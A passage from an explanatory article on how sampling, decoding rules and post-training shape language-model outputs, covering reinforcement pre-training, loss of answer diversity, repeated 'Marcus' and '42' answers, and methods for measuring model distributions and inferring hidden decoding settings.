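This doesn't prove that the sharpened distribution lacks the right answers. Zhang and colleagues allowed longer texts but kept the same number of blocks and rewriting attempts. Each attempt therefore had to cover more tokens, and the program may have remained far from its target. Karan and Du also say, in slides on their work, that how far sharpening explains reinforcement learning "can depend on the setting".

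### Writing a thought before predicting the next token

Developers can also combine reinforcement learning with ordinary text, as in Habryka's scheme of scoring only the last character of a chain of thought. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) did something very similar in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. Their model reads part of a text and writes eight chains of thought that each end in a prediction. It gets a reward of 1 for each prediction that matches how the text continues.

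This procedure differs from ordinary training because the model samples a thought, and only then can it get credit for tokens that help it predict later ones. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that without the thought, the procedure is analogous to standard next-token training. The average reward for a model that predicts directly is the probability it gives to the true token, and ordinary training raises the logarithm of that same probability.

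The reward of 1 or 0 also encourages the model to always predict the most likely token, whereas the usual loss encourages it to give each token a probability that matches how often it occurs. If a text continues with one token 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, a model that predicts them at those rates is right 58% of the time, while a model that always predicts the first is right 70% of the time.

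Dong and colleagues started from a 14-billion-weight model that had already learned to reason by distillation, and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. On the hardest tokens, the original model was right 20.4% of the time when it predicted directly and only 1.4% when it wrote a thought first. After training, it was right 23.8% of the time when it wrote a thought first. Most of the rise from 1.4% probably came from learning to do an unfamiliar task. The 3.3-point gain over the original model's direct prediction is more informative, but it requires the model to write a whole chain of thought for each token.

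The training also improved accuracy on other tasks, from 68.9% to 71.1% on a set of general knowledge and reasoning questions. But the model could already reason before this training, so the experiment doesn't show that the scheme would teach a base model to reason.

*RLP* makes this criticism and starts from a base model with 1.7 billion weights. It also replaces the reward of 1 or 0 with a graded one. If $c$ is the thought, $x_t$ the true next token and $x_{<t}$ the text before it, the reward is

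$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\bar{p}$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. A thought earns a positive reward only if it makes the true token more probable than the copy does. The average reward equals the reduction in the ordinary next-token loss, so this scheme doesn't push the model to commit to one token.

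The average score on a set of mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3 to 36.0, while a model that continued ordinary training on the same text scored 30.9. After both models went through the same further training, the first still scored higher, but by a smaller margin, 42.5 to 39.9.

Both schemes score a thought only on the next prediction of the text, and the prediction after that starts again from the true text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) extends the target to the next segment of text, so the reward for a thought can depend on a longer continuation.

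### A narrower range of answers

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the trained model used about 3 different openings in 16 answers, while the base model used nearly 16. Rewarding right answers doesn't require this loss of variety, because if two methods always solve a problem, a model gets the same reward whether it uses both or only one.

The training process can favour one solution over another even when both earn the same reward. Suppose a model uses method X 30% of the time and method Y 10% of the time, both always work, and its other answers are wrong. The two methods have the same advantage, but X comes up three times as often, so it gets three times as much reinforcement. If small policy-gradient steps adjust a separate score for each option until 99% of the answers are right, the model will use X about 95% of the time and Y about 4%. This preference for X is an inductive bias in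 the strict sense, because it decides between equally rewarded solutions.

Making the trained model's output more random doesn't undo the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its next-token choices were as uncertain as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but fell short of the base model's at large $k$. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of eight during training also helped slightly. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although such a penalty might be expected to preserve variety.

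Zhang and colleagues found that most of the accuracy doesn't depend on the narrowing. When the base model used the trained model's top tokens only where the two disagreed, it still produced almost 10 different openings in 16 answers. With 256 attempts per problem, this combination solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model could be due to chance, and the combination requires running both models at every token. But the lead over the trained model suggests that reinforcement learning had taught that model useful choices, which its narrow range of answers partly hid.

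## Which tests separate the effect of sampling from the effect of training?

Each of the four kinds of claim needs its own test, because evidence for one often has no bearing on the others.

| Kind of claim | Test | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rule | Keep the weights and the prompt fixed, and change the rule | Why the model has these probabilities |
| Learned distribution | Read the token probabilities, or draw many plain samples | Which part of training produced them, or how the model responds to other prompts |
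| Training incentive | Work out which model the objective scores best, or train with a changed objective | Whether real training reaches that model |
| Inductive bias | Train different learners on the same data, and test them in new contexts | Whether other learners, or much larger ones, would do the same |

The decoding rule is worth checking first, because a difference between two models' answers is evidence about training only if both models use the same rule.

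Changing the objective, as myopic training does, also needs care, because a new objective can make a solution easier to find without changing which solution scores best. Tests of inductive bias need several training runs, since a different random seed can change the answers.

### A hundred answers of "Marcus"

Smith's *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!* describes about 37,500 requests for random names, made to five of Anthropic's Claude models in early 2026. When given a prompt to choose a male given name at random and return it in a fixed format, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" all 100 times.

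Let $q$ be the combined probability of all other answers. If the calls are independent, the chance of 100 identical answers is $(1-q)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

The 95% upper bound on the combined probability of all other answers is about 3%. This bound applies to this combination of model, prompt and settings.

The calculation also assumes that the service generated each answer separately. If it had stored the first answer and returned it 99 more times, the 100 answers would count as one. But Smith also tried adding a different string of 32 random characters to each prompt, so that the service couldn't reuse a stored answer to a repeated prompt, and all 111 answers were still "Marcus".

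Smith says only that the temperature was the default and didn't read the token probabilities, so the result doesn't show what probability the model learned to give "Marcus". Under plain sampling, that probability would have to be at least about 97% to produce the result. At temperature 0.5, 85% would be enough if there were only one other name, because squaring turns odds of 5.7 to 1 into about 32 to 1. Under greedy decoding, "Marcus" would only have to be the most probable name.

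At one point Smith writes that the model puts 40% of its probability on "Marcus". At that probability, plain sampling would produce "Marcus" 100 times in a row about once in $10^{40}$ attempts, so the 40% figure can be right only if the decoding rule suppressed nearly all the other names.

The 100 answers don't show what caused the preference either. Smith's explanation is that "Marcus" is what a random male name looks like in the training text, but the experiment didn't examine any training text. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, could also have caused the preference.

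Smith also tried a longer prompt that asked for a name from any culture in history and told the model to imagine a uniform distribution. With this prompt, Opus 4.5 no longer gave the same name every time. But Sonnet 4.5, another Claude model, answered "Amara" 105 times out of 105 when the longer prompt asked for a female name. Training determined how each model responds to each wording, so changing the prompt can't separate the prompt's effect from that of the data or the post-training. To separate these effects, researchers need the same model before and after post-training, and preferably its training text as well.

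### The same effect in a controlled study

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) made such a comparison in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They first asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for random choices at temperature 1, calling it 200 times for each request. Asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

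Names in fiction show a similar pattern. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested ways to make names more varied in stories from 20 models. Banning a list of known favourites made those names rarer, but other names then became too common. Explaining why a model's answers are so concentrated is therefore partly separate from explaining why it favours "Marcus" or 42.

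Jang and colleagues measured GPT-4o's token probabilities for prompts that stated a target, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30%. The top token's log-probability exceeded the runner-up's by 3.75 to more than 16 nats, depending on the target. A gap of 14 nats makes the top token over a million times as probable as the runner-up. Reducing that to 70:30 odds would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allowed at most 2. So the probability is already concentrated on one token in the learned distribution, before the decoding rule is applied.

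Another test compared open models before and after post-training by measuring their total variation distance from the target. For a coin, this is the gap between the share of heads and the correct share. On a fair coin, the distance was 0.05 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.41 for the post-trained version, which produced one side about 91% of the time. Averaged over five targets, the distance was larger after post-training in all three model families, although the post-trained Llama did better than its base on a 70/30 coin.

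For OLMo-2, whose developers released the model at every stage, the average distance grew each time:

| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Next-token training | 0.236 |
| Then training on example answers | 0.321 |
| Then training on preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| Then reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.442 |

Any further training might have had this effect, so Jang and colleagues also tested a Qwen2.5 model that had been trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly without instructions. Its distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the version trained to follow instructions. They also added varying fractions of the weight change from Qwen2.5's instruction training to the base model. The distance rose with the fraction added, and rose further when they added 125% of the change.

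This is good evidence that post-training increases the concentration, at least in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. It doesn't show how much each stage contributes by itself, because each stage started from the model the previous one produced. The base models weren't reliable either, and all three failed on both targets with five unequal options.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) examined training text to study which names models use most. They generated 20,000 stories by giving four models prompts like "Write a story". The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, and Marcus was among the next most common names. One of the models was a version of OLMo 3, whose training text is public. The most common name in its stories was Elara, which made up about 6,600 of every million words. Elara made up 108 of every million words in the stories used for its post-training,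 and about 1 per million in the fiction used earlier in its training.

Counting names in the training text would therefore not have predicted the name the model uses most. This counts against explanations like Smith's, though it concerns another model and another task. The evidence isn't conclusive even for OLMo, because a model that imitated its training text perfectly would match the rate of "Elara" after open prompts like "Write a story", which could be much higher than the rate over all stories. A direct test would be to remove the stories containing "Elara" and repeat the post-training.

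### What a coin's probability can mean

Even with full access to the probabilities, one has to know what they are supposed to represent. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish three possibilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but people write about heads more often than tails, so that 75% of texts about its tosses report heads. The ideal probability of "heads" then depends on the task:

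| What the probability represents | Example prompt | Ideal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion: how people continue a text | "I tossed the coin and it landed on" | "Heads" with probability 0.75 |
| Response: the best answer to a request | "Predict how the coin will land." | "Heads" every time |
| Event: how often something happens | "How likely is heads?" | "60%" |

Accuracy, like the reward of 1 or 0 for next-token predictions, is highest if the model always predicts the more likely outcome. So a model that answers "heads" in every call may be giving the best possible prediction, and its output probability of 1 doesn't mean it represents the coin as certain to land heads.

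Wagner and Abend argue that many studies confuse these distributions. Some treat the probability of generating an answer as the model's confidence that the answer is correct, and then conclude that instruction training damages calibration. But if a model is 70% sure of a birth date and has no better candidate, it should give that date every time and express its confidence in the wording of the answer.

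This explains less about requests for a random draw, where no answer is more accurate than another. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random coin flip, it answered "heads" in 85% of calls. Scoring each answer separately doesn't penalise this, since "heads" is an acceptable flip every time. Even a slight preference for one answer can then decide the outcome. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research in which human raters preferred familiar text, which would be one such preference. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of answers together instead.

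They also found that GPT-4o can describe distributions that it can't sample from. Given the 70/30 target, it answered A in all 200 calls, but it gave 70% and 30% when they asked it to describe the distribution. Across five tasks, the average distance from the target was 0.52 for repeated answers and 0.03 for descriptions. The repeated answers alone would have suggested that the model had missed the instruction.

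*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models choose almost evenly between two sides when prompted in one language but nearly always pick the same side when prompted in another.

### Separate draws and lists

In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) compared two ways of measuring the distribution that a prompt produces. They asked for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the first method, they kept the prompt fixed and read the probability of every two-decimal number from 0.00 to 0.99. This gives the distribution of plain sampling without drawing any samples. In the second, the model wrote a list, so each number could depend on the ones before it.

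The first method generally came closer to the even distribution. However, the lists were sampled at a temperature of 0.8, with two kinds of truncation and a repetition penalty, so the comparison changed the decoding rule as well as the context. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that lists might do better with other settings. They also found larger errors in Alpaca-7B, an instruction-trained version of LLaMA-7B, than in the original model. The example numbers in the prompt also affected the results.

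In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 distributions, either in separate calls or in a single response. Both methods used temperature 1 without truncation. With separate calls, ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. With a single response, the typical model passed on about one distribution in 15.

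A list can look more random than separate draws because a model that has just written several heads can switch to tails. A random-looking list therefore doesn't show that the model would give heads and tails equal probability in a fresh conversation. The list is also a single long sample, so 1,000 numbers in it aren't 1,000 independent observations.

For separate calls, Zhao and colleagues split the error into a fixed bias and sampling noise that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of calls. If a model should produce heads 50% of the time but its true rate is 85%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points with 200 calls and 0.25 with 20,000. More calls bring the estimate closer to 85% but leave the 35-point bias unchanged.

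### Training models to match a stated distribution

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, changed the training instead. They further trained 12 existing models on requests for one random number from a named distribution. In one version, they trained the models to match the correct probability of every possible next token. In the other, they drew answers from the distribution and trained the models on them with the ordinary next-token loss.

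Both versions worked for 12 types of distribution left out of training, including coins with a stated bias. The typical error fell by a factor of two to four. No temperature setting gave the original models both valid answers and a fit as good as the retrained models'.

The effect carried over to requests in ordinary language, though unevenly. Baldelli and colleagues gave the models 102 requests for things like a name, a city or an animal, 100 times each. The share of distinct answers to a request was 10.9% with the original Qwen3-14B, 49.1% after the first kind of training and 35.9% after the second. The share rose significantly in eight of the 12 models but fell in the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models. These requests have no single correct distribution, so the test measures variety and can't show whether the answers have the right frequencies.

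The training had mixed effects on other tasks. When writing multiple-choice questions, most models spread the correct answers more evenly over A, B, C and D. But the first kind of training made seven models produce fewer questions in a usable format. Accuracy on school arithmetic fell substantially, perhaps because the new training used only short answers without working.

The second version kept the ordinary loss and changed only the examples, so it shows that next-token training can teach a model to spread its answers if the training text contains enough examples of spread-out answers to the same request. It doesn't show that a lack of such examples caused the original concentration, since training can also correct a problem with another cause.

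### Hidden settings and rare outputs

Many companies don't let users see token probabilities. Renda and colleagues couldn't use their first method on GPT-4 for this reason. Jang and colleagues could see probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4o. The exact probability of any other token was unknown, although it couldn't be higher than that of the 20th.

Companies may also hide the decoding rule, but users can sometimes infer it from the output. In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used prompts with many almost equally likely answers and counted how many different ones came back. Suppose one prompt has 500 adverbs as about equally likely answers, and another has the names of the 12 months. Top-k sampling with k set to 10 returns ten adverbs and ten months. Nucleus sampling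 with a threshold of 0.8 returns about 400 adverbs and ten months. So if the two counts are the same, the rule is probably top-k, and if they differ greatly, top-k is unlikely.

Their estimates of k were off by only 0.9 to 2.3 on average for four open models with known settings. They then repeatedly asked the winter 2022–23 version of ChatGPT to roll a 20-sided die, and it returned only 14 of the 20 numbers. From this and three other prompts, they estimated that it used nucleus sampling with a threshold of about 0.81.

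Ippolito and colleagues couldn't check this figure, which depends on the model's probabilities before truncation. If all 20 numbers had been equally likely, seeing exactly 14 of them would imply a threshold between 0.65 and 0.70. They instead assumed that ChatGPT's probabilities resembled those of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and got 0.79 from the die. The missing numbers might also have had almost no probability before truncation. This is a greater problem with a model that answers 42 in 78% of calls, since it will leave out many numbers under any sampling rule. Stored answers and reused random seeds can also look like truncation.

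Rare outputs are hard to detect even when the sampling settings are known. If an output has probability $p$, one needs about $3/p$ independent draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or about 3,000 draws for an output that occurs once in a thousand. If truncation removes the output, no number of draws will produce it.

Reading the token probabilities avoids sampling error for a particular text, however improbable it is. But many questions are about a type of text, such as answers that restate a maths problem. There are too many possible restatements to add up all their probabilities, so one has to draw samples and count. If 10 answers out of 100 contain a restatement, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 18%.

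### Rewording three common claims

"The model always picks the most likely next word" is a claim about the decoding rule. Someone who has checked the settings could more accurately say, "This service uses greedy decoding, so it always picks the model's highest-probability token."

Next-token training doesn't reward a model for choosing words that make later words easier to predict. The model's internal computation may still prepare for later words, and reinforcement learning may have rewarded choices that help later. So we can't conclude that a model is unable to plan just because it was trained to predict the next word.

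With Smith's prompt and the default settings, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" 100 times out of 100, so all other answers together probably have a chance of less than about 3% under those conditions. The test doesn't show whether this comes from the training text, the post-training or the wording of the prompt, so we can't conclude from it that the training text is full of men called Marcus.
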